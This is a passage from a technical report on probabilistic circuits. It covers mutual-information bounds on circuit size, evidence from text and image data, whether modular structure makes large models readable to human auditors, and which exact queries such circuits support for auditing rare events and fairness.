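Zhao and colleagues also tested fixed grouping without circuits. They trained Transformers whose attention had to follow a fixed tree, so the models could combine tokens only in a prescribed order. On Penn Treebank, the unrestricted Transformer had a loss of 3.818, while the two restricted ones had losses of 3.827 and 3.871. Fixed grouping therefore raised the loss on real text by only 0.01 to 0.05 nats per token, though Zhao and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that it hurts performance. If fixed grouping explains most of the circuits' disadvantage on text, it must do so in combination with some other property of circuits.

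### A bound from mutual information

The copying experiment suggests a way to calculate how large a circuit must be without relying on a worst-case distribution. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much we can learn about one group of variables from another. For example, if a random 12-digit reference number appears at the top and bottom of a letter, the letter's two halves share log₂ 10^12, or about 40 bits.

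Any node in the vtree of a structured-decomposable circuit splits the variables into those below it, *A*, and all the others, *B*. Suppose the circuit has *d* components at this split, meaning *d* circuit nodes that each compute a distribution over the variables in *A*. Everything the circuit computes about *A* reaches the root through these components, so the circuit's distribution is a sum of *d* terms, each of which multiplies a function of *A* by a function of *B*.

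With non-negative weights, this sum is a mixture. A hidden variable *Z* selects one of the *d* terms, and *A* and *B* are independent once *Z* is known. Whatever *A* reveals about *B* must therefore go through *Z*, which gives the following inequality, also derived by Shao and Liu:

I(A; B) ≤ I(A; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ d

Here *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a variable. A variable with *d* values has an entropy of at most log₂ *d*. If *A* and *B* share 40 bits, the circuit needs at least 2^40 (about 10^12) components at the cut. In the letter example, that is one for each possible reference number.

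The inequality explains the failures in the copying experiment. With a vocabulary of 512, each token carries 9 bits, so 16 tokens and their copies share 144 bits. Both mismatched layouts separate every token from its copy at the top of the vtree, so an exact circuit would need 2^144 components there, about 2 × 10^43. In the matched layouts, every cut separates at most one token from its copy, so an exact circuit needs at most 512 components at any cut. The experiment was an extreme case, since the dependence in natural data will rarely all lie across one cut.

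The matched layout for distant copies also shows how much information a small circuit can carry with the right layout. The two halves of the sequence share 144 bits, but the vtree has no cut between them, so this information passes through 16 separate pairs. Zhao and colleagues present a theorem that structured-decomposable circuits can match Transformers on some division of the variables. Their proof establishes only an upper limit on what the circuit can do, but this example comes close to it.

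The bound holds even if the circuit can subtract, because the mutual information is at most log₂ *d* bits for a sum of *d* terms, whatever their signs. We can prove this by dividing each entry in the joint probability table for *A* and *B* by the square root of the product of its row and column totals. The mutual information is at most log₂ of the sum of the squares of the new entries. This sum equals the sum of the new table's squared singular values, and it is at most *d* because at most *d* singular values are non-zero and none exceeds 1. A squared circuit can have up to *d*² terms, so its limit is 2 log₂ *d* bits.

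Approximation relaxes the bound by a known amount. A circuit with non-negative weights that is used to compress data can save at most log₂ *d* bits per sample by exploiting the dependence between *A* and *B*, whereas a perfect model saves the full mutual information. If *A* and *B* share 40 bits of information and log₂ *d* is 19, the circuit must use on average at least 21 more bits per sample than a perfect model. If each sample is a passage of 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.02 bits per token, which would hardly affect the usual benchmark score. Whether the loss matters depends on what information the circuit fails to capture.

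Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues constructed an almost independent distribution that has very little mutual information across any cut, but representing it exactly still takes an exponentially large circuit.

#### Circuits that mix different splits

The bound doesn't transfer to decomposable circuits in general, because their branches can divide the variables differently. One branch may keep two dependent variables together while another separates them, so no single cut has a fixed set of *d* components through which all the information must pass.

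In the earlier example with 1,000 variables and three pairings, any cut that separates 120 of the 1,500 possible pairs carries at least 40 bits, because a third of those pairs are active on average. A structured-decomposable circuit whose vtree makes such a cut needs about 10^12 components at that cut. The small decomposable circuit doesn't need that many, because none of its branches has to separate a pair that is active in that branch.

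Using separate branches becomes less effective when a sample contains many dependencies in unpredictable places. Suppose the reference number can appear at any two positions in a letter of 1,000 characters. There are fewer than 500,000 pairs of positions, so a circuit could have one branch for each. With three different reference numbers, each appearing twice, this method would need about 10^17 branches. A better design might share parts between branches, and nobody has proved how large a circuit for this kind of data must be.

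For now, the structured bound applies to most large circuits that people train. Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) notes in *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* that structured-decomposable circuits are relatively easy to implement on AI accelerators. Zhao and colleagues found no effective way to train the broader class on natural text.

### Measurements on text

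The Monarch model for text8 has 2^19 (524,288) hidden states, so it can carry at most 19 bits from the first half of a passage to the second, which is about enough to specify four arbitrary characters. It can track the general topic or style of a passage, but not several unpredictable names and numbers at once.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured how much information adjacent blocks of text share. They used LLaMA 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, to estimate how predictable the second block is with and without the first, and took the difference as an estimate of the mutual information. They also tried a second method that replaces the first block with one from another text. With both methods, the estimated mutual information in old books and Wikipedia articles grew as a power of the length, L^β, over thousands of tokens.

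Earlier estimates of the exponent β vary widely. Wolfgang Hilberg suggested about 0.5 in 1990, based on passages of up to 100 characters. A later study based on compression gave about 0.95 for texts of millions of tokens, which Chen and colleagues think is probably too high. Another gave 0.82 but had a serious bias. Chen and colleagues think their own methods probably underestimate β.

For any positive exponent β, the number of components the bound requires grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the two halves of a 100-token passage share 10 bits. If β is 0.5, the halves of a 1,600-token passage share 40 bits, which requires about 10^12 components. At 3,200 tokens they share 57 bits, which requires about 10^17. If β is 0.82, the halves already share 40 bits at about 540 tokens. Changing the assumed 10 bits would change these lengths considerably,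 but the number of components would still grow faster than any polynomial.

This is the best evidence that natural data need very large circuits, but the measurements are estimates, not lower bounds. They depend on two prediction errors, one with the first block available and one without it, which may not cancel. The language model may also have seen some of the books and articles during training, which would distort both predictions.

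The measurements also cover only cuts that separate the beginning of a passage from its end. A hidden Markov model has to make such a cut, but another vtree could divide the text differently. Every vtree has a node with between a third and two thirds of the variables below it, so the bound for structured-decomposable circuits depends on whichever such division has the least mutual information. Splitting a text into alternate words would probably give much more mutual information than splitting it in the middle, because neighbouring words depend strongly on each other. The middle cut is therefore plausibly among those with the least, but Chen and colleagues' measurements don't establish that.

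A model can also represent the world in forms other than text. Suppose 20 bridges cross a city's river, and traffic on one side depends on traffic on the other only through which bridges have jams. The two sides then share at most 20 bits of information, so the bound requires at most about a million components at this cut. A model of the streets could be much smaller than a model of everything people write about them.

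### Images and unused capacity

For images, Shao and Liu measured both what the data require and what their trained circuits achieved. They divided the variables in each image crop in 563 ways, corresponding to the cuts in their circuit. To measure dependence in the data, they trained neural networks to take one part of a crop and pick the other part from 4,096 candidates. Success at this task gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two parts.

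The average lower bound was 8.37 bits, which would require at least 331 components. At the most demanding cut, the bound was 11.93 bits even after allowing for sampling error, which would require about 3,900 components. The largest circuit in the study had 2,048 states, so it could fall slightly short at that cut, but the Monarch image circuits have 16,384. By this measure, images do not yet require larger circuits than people have already trained.

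The true requirement could be far higher, because a test with 4,096 candidates can demonstrate at most log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, and the highest result is close to that limit. Demonstrating 40 bits would take about 10^12 candidates.

The trained circuits carried much less information than their size allowed. With 2,048 states, they could carry up to 11 bits across each cut, but they carried only 3.62 on average and used less than half of their capacity at every cut. Each doubling of the number of states added an average of only 0.23 bits. If that rate continued, a circuit would need about 3 billion states to reach 8.37 bits, even though the bound would allow as few as 331. This extrapolation is crude, and the bound gives only a minimum, but it shows that the size of a trained circuit can greatly overstate the size that the data require.

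A circuit's states can be redundant. In the extreme case, all the states of a latent variable start with identical parameters, and Shao and Liu prove that the usual training methods then keep them identical. The circuit behaves as if the variable had one state, and the mutual information across the cut stays at zero however many states there are. In practice, researchers initialize the parameters randomly, but many states may still end up behaving similarly.

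Choosing better starting values and a better tree improved the log-likelihood by 9 to 12 nats per image. At 1,024 states, this gain was nearly as large as the gain from the previous doubling in size. But the gain is only about 0.02 bits per colour value, while the gap between the Monarch circuits and the best neural model was 0.9 bits. Poor starting values therefore explain only a small part of the gap, unless much better ones remain to be found.

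The search for a circuit's structure may cause further losses. Ju (2026), in *SymCircuit*, argues that common algorithms can't recover from early mistakes, because they decide how to divide the variables one step at a time and never revisit a decision. Ju trained a Transformer to propose complete structures instead. On a small benchmark, however, this method did slightly worse than LearnSPN, one of the step-by-step algorithms it was meant to improve on. It is still unclear how much bad structural decisions increase circuit size.

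### What measurement would settle the question

For structured-decomposable circuits, it would be most useful to know the lowest mutual information between the two sides of any balanced division of natural data, and how it grows with the amount of data. If this minimum stayed below about 20 bits for long passages, the bound would give no reason to expect circuits larger than those that already exist. If it exceeded 100 bits, an accurate circuit of this type would need more than 10^30 components, which is too many to build.

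Researchers could start with Chen and colleagues' method, but they would need a model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, because an ordinary language model predicts only from left to right. They could check the method by adding the same random reference numbers to both sides of a division of the text. Each 12-digit number should raise the estimate by about 40 bits, and any difference from that would measure the error.

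No comparable measurement exists for circuits that mix different splits, so the evidence would have to come from training them. Researchers could train circuits that combine increasing numbers of layouts, with thousands of components in each, on natural text. They could also train circuits of the same design on artificial text generated by another circuit of the same size. An exact solution would exist for the artificial text, so any shortfall there would be due to training. If the circuits learned the artificial text well but predicted natural text poorly, and the gap hardly narrowed as they grew, that would be strong evidence that natural text needs much larger circuits.

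## Whether readability depends on total size or on local structure

Even if natural data need circuits with hundreds of billions of edges, those circuits are unreadable only if the effort of reading them depends on their size. On the size hypothesis, effort grows with the number of parts, so a circuit a thousand times larger takes about a thousand times longer to understand. On the module hypothesis, effort grows with the number of distinct modules and the links between them. A module is a group of nodes that a person can learn once and then recognise elsewhere, so further copies take very little extra effort to understand.

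### Near-decomposability

The module hypothesis goes back to the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate fairly well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

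Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature of the room next door.

This greatly reduces what a person has to learn. If the building has 100 rooms with ten cubicles each, heat might flow between 499,500 pairs of cubicles. Someone who treats each room as a unit needs to learn only the 45 pairs inside each room and the 4,950 pairs of rooms, or 9,450 in all. Repetition also helps, as when Simon describes an array of 64 letters with 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur.

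Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of the conceivable ones, though he thinks they are common in nature. He leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they overlook whatever is not. Ruthenis's argument from human understanding to the structure of the world is open to the same doubt, since the world would look hierarchical to people in either case.

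Simon's property is different from decomposability in a circuit, since the sum nodes of a decomposable circuit can still link everything to everything else.

### How much time modules could save

Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit has a billion nodes and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading all of them would take about 317 years without a break. If the circuit consists entirely of copies of 1,000 distinct modules with 200 nodes each, reading each module once covers 200,000 nodes and takes about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks.

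The second figure assumes that each module means the same thing wherever it occurs, and it leaves out the time needed to read the links between modules. A billion nodes make five million copies of a 200-node module. If the reader also spends ten seconds on how each copy connects to the rest, the total rises to about 14,400 hours, or seven working years. The total stays near 560 hours only if the connections also follow a pattern that the reader can learn once.

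Repetition doesn't make a circuit readable if the repeated module is enormous. The largest text circuit described above uses the same transition weights at every step, so a reader has to learn them only once. But there are roughly 800 million of them, and learning them at ten seconds each would take about 250 years.

### Whether circuits have such modules

Circuits meet one of the conditions for modules very well, because each node represents the same distribution no matter which higher node uses it. Independence can also be local. *Sum-Product Graphical Models* (2017) contrasts these circuits with simple mixtures of trees, in which a single context variable selects a model for all the variables. In a circuit, several context variables can each affect only some of the other variables. One part of a circuit might therefore describe how two streets become independent when a bridge is closed,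 without mentioning the rest of the city.

Circuits reuse their parts in two ways, with different effects on size. When several higher nodes share one sub-circuit, its edges are counted only once. If the same pattern applies to different sets of variables, as in the thirty rain-and-street pairs, the circuit needs a separate copy for each set, which adds to the count.

However, knowing which variables are below a node often does little to explain what the node is for. A hidden Markov model with 524,288 states has more than half a million nodes at each step that describe the same remaining characters and differ only in their probabilities. *Sum-Product Graphical Models* acknowledges that even designing a circuit by hand is not always intuitive.

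Whether the links are weak also depends on the question. Suppose the navigation model has a branch for flood days with a weight of 0.001, small enough that a reader might reasonably skip it. A certain bridge closes with probability 0.5 in the flood branch and 0.0001 in the rest of the circuit. Once the bridge closes, the flood branch has a probability of 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0000999), or about 83%, and it largely determines every further prediction. New evidence can thus turn a negligible link in a circuit into the most important one, whereas the walls in Simon's building keep their thickness. An auditor interested in rare disasters therefore can't rely on the weights to decide what to skip.

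### Attempts to explain learned circuits

In *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021) try to make learned circuits more readable by converting each one into a tree of context-specific independences, which are statements that certain variables are independent in certain circumstances. In their small example about an exam, one such statement is that writing the exam, studying and passing are independent among students who don't write it.

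The ExSPN method produces one statement for each product node, because a product node treats groups of variables as independent. It is hard to say when each statement applies, since the circuit expresses this only through unnamed hidden states. ExSPN assigns each training example to the branches that contribute most to its probability. It then trains a small decision tree to predict, from the observed variables, which examples belong to a given branch. The variables that matter most in this tree are used to describe when the statement applies. The result contains no hidden variables, but its descriptions are approximate.

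Karanam and colleagues tested ExSPN on 11 datasets with 4 to 70 variables. They then discarded statements that covered few examples or whose descriptions matched the circuit's branches poorly. The table gives results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Variables | Product nodes | Statements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 23 |
| Adult | 15 | 263 | 19 |
| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 4 |
| Pregnancy study | 8 | 104 | 31 |
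| MSNBC | 17 | 8 | 8 |

A person could easily read any of these lists, but it is less clear how much they reveal about the circuits. For Abalone, the filter removed 190 of 194 statements, and the researchers did not measure how much of the circuit's distribution the remaining four describe. The statements also leave out the weights, so a reader learns which variables are independent but not how likely any outcome is.

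To check correctness, Karanam and colleagues trained circuits on samples from three small Bayesian networks with known independences. Between 83% and 88% of the extracted statements were correct. In one network, where a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, ExSPN extracted the false statement that the two causes are independent when the alarm sounds. In fact, once the alarm has sounded, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The error could have come from the circuit or from the translation, and a reader could not tell which from the statement.

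The only human check in the pregnancy study was by a medical expert who co-wrote the paper. He confirmed the independences in the first two levels of the tree.

ExSPN may also scale badly, because it turns the circuit into a tree by copying every shared sub-circuit once for each node that uses it. A hidden Markov model with two states and 40 steps has a few hundred edges, but the corresponding tree has 2^40 branches, about a trillion. Pruning could keep the tree small, but it would discard most of the model. Karanam and colleagues leave scaling to large numbers of variables for future work.

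### Experiments with readers

Few experiments have measured how size affects understanding, and the models in them are tiny. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, because most of the others had failed the practice questions. The participants read short sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien in various circumstances. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one circumstance would make a difference.

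In one pair of experiments, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each additional line added about one second to the time participants took to answer correctly, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas. In another pair, the researchers varied the number of new concepts, such as a combination of circumstances that recurred in several rules. Each new concept added about six seconds. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed.

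The difference between one second and six suggests that the number of parts is a poor measure of effort. But another result seems to count against modules, since people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

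This experiment gave modules little chance to help, because each named concept appeared only twice after its definition and every question concerned a new alien with new rules. If learning a concept takes six seconds and each use saves one second, learning it saves time overall only from the seventh use. A module that occurs thousands of times in a circuit could save much more time. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work through a model faster.

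Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks by hand, and counted the operations a computer would need to reach the same answer. This count differs from model size because it can vary with the input. One of their decision trees takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and the largest networks were too difficult for them.

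This suggests that the readability of decision trees depends more on local structure than on total size, because each prediction needs only one path. It also suggests that large circuits will be hard to read, because a marginal query uses every edge. However, the three kinds of model differed in layout as well as in operations, so the number of operations may not explain all of the difference between them.

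A correct explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well participants could predict a model's classifications of artificial time series using explanations of controlled accuracy. Moderately inaccurate explanations led to worse predictions, but even with fully correct ones, only some participants predicted well. So a perfect list of modules might still leave many readers unable to predict what a circuit will do.

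### Sparse neural networks

The best evidence about larger models comes from neural networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers wanted to know whether each behaviour would then depend on a small, separate part of the network. They call such a part a circuit, but this report calls it a "task circuit" to distinguish it from a probabilistic circuit.

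They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the model's performance above a set level. To remove a node, they fixed its value at its average over the training data. Among models with equal overall performance, the task circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

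The task circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers its type. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then carries the type to where the closing mark belongs.

A second task circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. From reading these few parts, Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would make errors on very long lists, because the extra length would dilute the average. They tested the complete model and found this error, which dense models of similar ability also made.

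Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its performance and made its task circuits smaller. This comparison separates size from structure particularly well because the number of edges (non-zero weights) stayed the same, but there were more nodes for them to connect. The size hypothesis gives no reason to expect smaller task circuits in that case.

The links between the parts are more of a problem. The four main components for quotation marks have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. For brackets, the six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket mechanism without already knowing which task to look for. This matters for audits because an auditor often doesn't know in advance which behaviour is dangerous.

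Reading was also slow. The researchers studied three task circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time, including checks. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes, so an eight-hour day works out to 40 minutes per node, not ten seconds. At that rate, the 200,000 nodes in the earlier illustration would take about 133,000 hours, or a year for a team of 67 people. The same team would need 5,000 years to read a billion separate nodes.

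*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also points out that one weight can be part of many task circuits and contribute differently to each. Such a weight does not meet the condition that a part should mean the same thing wherever it is used.

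These readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect this method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. They also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Their results support the module hypothesis for simple behaviours in small models, but leave open the most important case, which is complex behaviour in capable models.

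### A library and a proof

Mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean, contains well over a million lines of definitions, theorems and proofs. Probably nobody understands all of it, but mathematicians use it every day. They search for a theorem, read its statement, look up any unfamiliar definitions and rely on Lean to have checked the proof. This works because later results depend only on the theorem's statement, which is a few lines long even if the proof runs to hundreds.

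The other object is a proof that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced by computer in 2016. They asked whether it is possible to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A program can check the proof of impossibility, but at about 200 terabytes it is too long for anyone to read.

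This proof is also modular in a sense, since it divides the problem into about a million cases that a computer can check separately. But the cases don't correspond to ideas that a mathematician could learn once and use again. Heule and his colleagues compressed the proof to 68 gigabytes, but that didn't make it easier to understand.

The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the proof is around a million times longer than the library. A fairer comparison would use an extract from the proof that is as long as the library. The extract would probably still be unreadable, since it would consist of millions of unnamed steps, each excluding some combination of colours. Another difference is that people wrote the library for other people to use, as with the game engines and codebases discussed earlier.

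A circuit has something like Mathlib's short statements only if its nodes have short descriptions. A higher node uses the whole distribution that a lower node computes. If that distribution covers hundreds of variables, it may have no accurate summary shorter than the sub-circuit that computes it. Such a summary already exists if somebody knows the sub-circuit's source, as with the compiled traffic grid.

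### The smallest model and the most interpretable one

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove results that count against even the claim that a smaller model is easier to read, which the size hypothesis implies. They consider world models for testing an AI agent in simulation. The agent can observe only the outcomes of its actions, so models that give those outcomes the same probabilities are equivalent to the agent. Rosas et al. ask which of these equivalent models to use.

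Their models keep a memory state, which each action and outcome updates. For an agent that only watches, such a model is a hidden Markov model. Merging states that behave identically can shrink the model but may still leave it larger than necessary, because a state can be redundant even if no other state behaves the same way.

For example, suppose an agent presses one of four buttons, and a screen shows one of four symbols at the next step. The first button leads to symbol 1 or 2 with equal probability, the second to 3 or 4, the third to 1 or 3, and the fourth to 2 or 4. The model has to store which button the agent pressed, so it has one memory state for each button. No mixture of three of these states reproduces the fourth, so a model that uses ordinary probabilities needs all four.

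If the model can use negative numbers, three states are enough. Adding the first two states and subtracting the third gives (½, ½, ½, ½) − (½, 0, ½, 0) = (0, ½, 0, ½), which is how the fourth behaves. Rosas and colleagues show that a linear transformation can always reduce a finite-state model of this kind to the smallest possible number of states. But after the fourth button, the three-state model is in its third state with a "probability" of −1. Nobody can simulate its hidden states by sampling, and a reader can't interpret them as situations the world might be in. The researchers call such models opaque.

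They reach a different result for predictive models, whose states contain only information from the past. These all reduce to the same smallest model, in which two histories lead to the same state exactly when they imply the same predictions. Each state has a precise meaning, as a summary of everything in the past that helps to predict the future. However, this model can need many more states than the smallest opaque one. For tracing a bad outcome back to its causes, they recommend another kind of model, which can run backwards, and they prove that only some models can be run this way.

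A larger circuit can be more readable than a smaller one. Allowing subtraction gives a small circuit for the spanning-tree distribution, but its intermediate values are no longer probabilities. The restriction to non-negative weights that makes some circuits enormous also lets a reader treat each node as a distribution.

*AI in a vat* doesn't prove that every efficient world model is hard to understand. It measures efficiency by the number of memory states, and the saving from negative numbers may be slight, as in the example with the buttons. "Interpretable" refers to what the states mean, and the researchers didn't test whether people could understand the models. A predictive model with a billion well-defined states could still be too large for anyone to learn. The results also don't rule out models that are fairly efficient and fairly readable. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and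 Interpretable World Models for Open-Ended Learning Agents*, proposes sparse Bayesian networks for this purpose, though he claims only that they may be both interpretable and practical at scale.

### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

Researchers could test the two hypotheses by building circuits in which size and the number of distinct modules vary separately. Each module could have 20 nodes. If a reader spends ten seconds on each node, the hypotheses make the following predictions, excluding time for the links.

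| Circuit | Nodes | Distinct modules | Size hypothesis | Module hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 5 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Large and repetitive | 2,000 | 5 | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| Large and varied | 2,000 | 100 | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |

If people need about as long for the large, repetitive circuit as for the varied one, size matters most, but if they need little longer than for the small one, the number of distinct modules matters more. A further version could use the same five modules but connect each copy to more of the others, which would show how much time the extra links add.

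Each person should see only one circuit, since anyone who had studied the small one would already know the modules in the repetitive one. The hidden states should have no names in any circuit, so that helpful labels don't affect the result. All participants could use software that searches the circuit and highlights identical parts. To measure understanding, the researchers could ask participants to predict how new evidence would change certain probabilities, and record how long they took to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The researchers could also alter one weight in one copy of a module and see who notices the change, because auditors have to find exceptions as well as patterns.

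Researchers could then extend the test to learned circuits by training one on data from the large, repetitive circuit and giving it to new readers. If the two circuits had the same size and nearly the same distribution, but people understood only the original, the training method would be the cause. Training might, for instance, have produced a hundred slightly different versions of each module, which software that looks for exact copies would miss.

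## What exact queries can and cannot reveal about a large circuit

People can both read and query a small circuit, such as the one for rain and a wet street. They can query a circuit with billions of edges but cannot read all of it. If a distribution needs a circuit with 10^30 edges, they can neither read nor query it, because no computer can store the circuit and a query has to visit every edge.

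The hidden Markov model behind Ctrl-G, a system that steers a language model, is too large for a person to read but small enough for a computer to process. *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) gives its size as 32,768 hidden states and 2 billion parameters. At ten seconds per parameter, reading it would take more than 600 years. For a passage of 100 tokens, the circuit has over 100 billion edges, which a processor that handles a trillion edges per second could cover in about a tenth of a second. The same processor would need more than twice the age of the universe for one pass over 10^30 edges.

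A lower bound large enough to put a circuit beyond any computer rules out the model itself, not only its readability. Queries can replace reading only when a circuit is too large for a person to read but small enough for a computer to handle, and a circuit can be that size without any exponential lower bound.

### Questions and their costs

Vergari and colleagues broke many queries into simple operations on circuits, such as multiplying two circuits or taking the logarithm of one, to work out how much computation each query requires. Several of these operations require compatible circuits, meaning circuits whose product nodes split the variables in the same way. The table shows what these and related results imply for the navigation software.

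| Query | Example | Properties required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | How likely is a jam on the bridge? | Smooth and decomposable | One pass |
| Conditional probability | How likely is a jam on the bridge if it rains? | Smooth and decomposable | Two passes |
| Most probable complete assignment | What is the likeliest state of the whole city if it rains? | Smooth, decomposable and deterministic | Linear in circuit size |
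| Expected prediction | What average delay does a second model predict? | Two compatible circuits | At most the product of their sizes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How much does the new version of the model differ from the old one? | Two compatible, deterministic circuits | At most the product of their sizes |
| Marginal MAP | What is the likeliest state of the 20 bridges, whatever happens elsewhere? | Special structure for the chosen variables | NP-hard without it |

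The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. To compute it, a program divides the first circuit by the second, takes the logarithm, multiplies by the first circuit and sums the result. Determinism is needed because 1/(a + b) is not 1/a + 1/b. It ensures that at most one of *a* and *b* is non-zero, so the program can take the reciprocal or logarithm of each branch separately.

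A number of steps equal to the product of two circuits' sizes could be impractical for the largest models, since two circuits with a billion edges each could require 10^18 steps. In practice the computation often takes far fewer. Vergari and colleagues learned deterministic circuits from 20 real datasets and found that multiplying two circuits produced one only slightly larger than the larger input. For the seven datasets in their main comparison, computing the divergence took between 0.3 and 65 seconds. The largest resulting circuit had just over 3 million edges, so these tests used circuits far smaller than the text models.

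The large text models are hidden Markov models, which generally aren't deterministic, and making a circuit deterministic can increase its size exponentially. Auditors therefore can't use the standard methods for finding the most probable assignment or computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because those methods require determinism. To compare two models, they could instead add up the squared differences between the models' probabilities, which requires only compatibility. But rare events barely affect that sum, because a difference of 10^-9 adds only 10^-18.

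Marginal MAP finds the most probable values of some variables after summing out the rest. Determinism is not enough to answer this query efficiently. In the deterministic rain circuit, the root separates rain from no rain, but once we sum out rain, both branches give a wet street a non-zero value, so we can no longer find the best answer by keeping one branch. For a single street we could compare two marginals, but 20 bridges have about a million combinations and 100 streets have 2^100.

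A circuit can have extra structure that makes the query easy for one chosen set of variables. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2021) points out that this doesn't help an auditor who wants to ask about other sets. Its solver deletes parts of the circuit that cannot affect the answer. In the paper's example, the root has two branches with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the second branch can never have a value above 0.84, so no answer that uses it can have a probability above 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.336. Once the solver finds any answer with a higher probability, it can delete that branch. This method solved more benchmark problems than existing solvers, and solved them faster, but its worst case is still exponential.

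A query can also return a model instead of a number. Peharz notes that summing out variables gives another circuit over the remaining variables. If an auditor is interested in only five bridges, a table with 32 rows can hold everything the model predicts about them, and filling it in takes 32 passes through the circuit. The auditor can read this table even if the circuit has a billion edges.

### An event with a probability of one in a billion

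Exact queries have their clearest advantage over testing when an event is very rare. Suppose a model of a city with three bridges has a flood branch with a weight of 0.001, in which each bridge closes independently with probability 0.01. In the other branch, each closes with probability 0.0001. The probability that all three close is

0.001 × 0.01³ + 0.999 × 0.0001³ ≈ 10^-9.

The auditor gets this number from one pass, and it is exact apart from rounding.

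An auditor who could only draw samples would need about three billion of them for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The chance that *n* samples all miss it is (1 − 10^-9)^n, which falls to 5% when *n* is (ln 20) × 10^9, or about 3.0 × 10^9. Estimating the probability to within about 10% would take around 100 sightings, which would require about 100 billion samples. A sample can take less computation than a pass because it follows only one branch at each sum node. But even if each sample takes a thousandth of the computation, three billion samples take as much as three million passes. Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and corrects for having done so, could greatly reduce the number of samples if the auditor knows which cases to draw, but it still gives an estimate rather than the exact probability.

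*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) accepts that testing can't provide formal guarantees, but considers it essential for systems whose failures have severe consequences. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a neural network's output is safe when its inputs are random. The method divides the input space into regions, identifies safe and unsafe ones, and keeps refining the division. To show that failures have a probability below 10^-9, such a method would have to leave less than 10^-9 of the probability in regions that are unsafe or undecided. A circuit gives the exact probability, provided the auditor can express the failure in a form the circuit can handle.

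### Fairness audits

Researchers have used exact queries to audit circuits for unfair decisions. They look for discrimination patterns, which are cases where revealing sensitive information changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a threshold the auditor sets. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant with a certain job and income a 62% chance of approval, but only 50% once the applicant also reveals their gender. The gap is 0.12, so this is a discrimination pattern if the threshold is 0.1. A model is fair by this standard if it has no such pattern, whatever else the applicant has or hasn't revealed.

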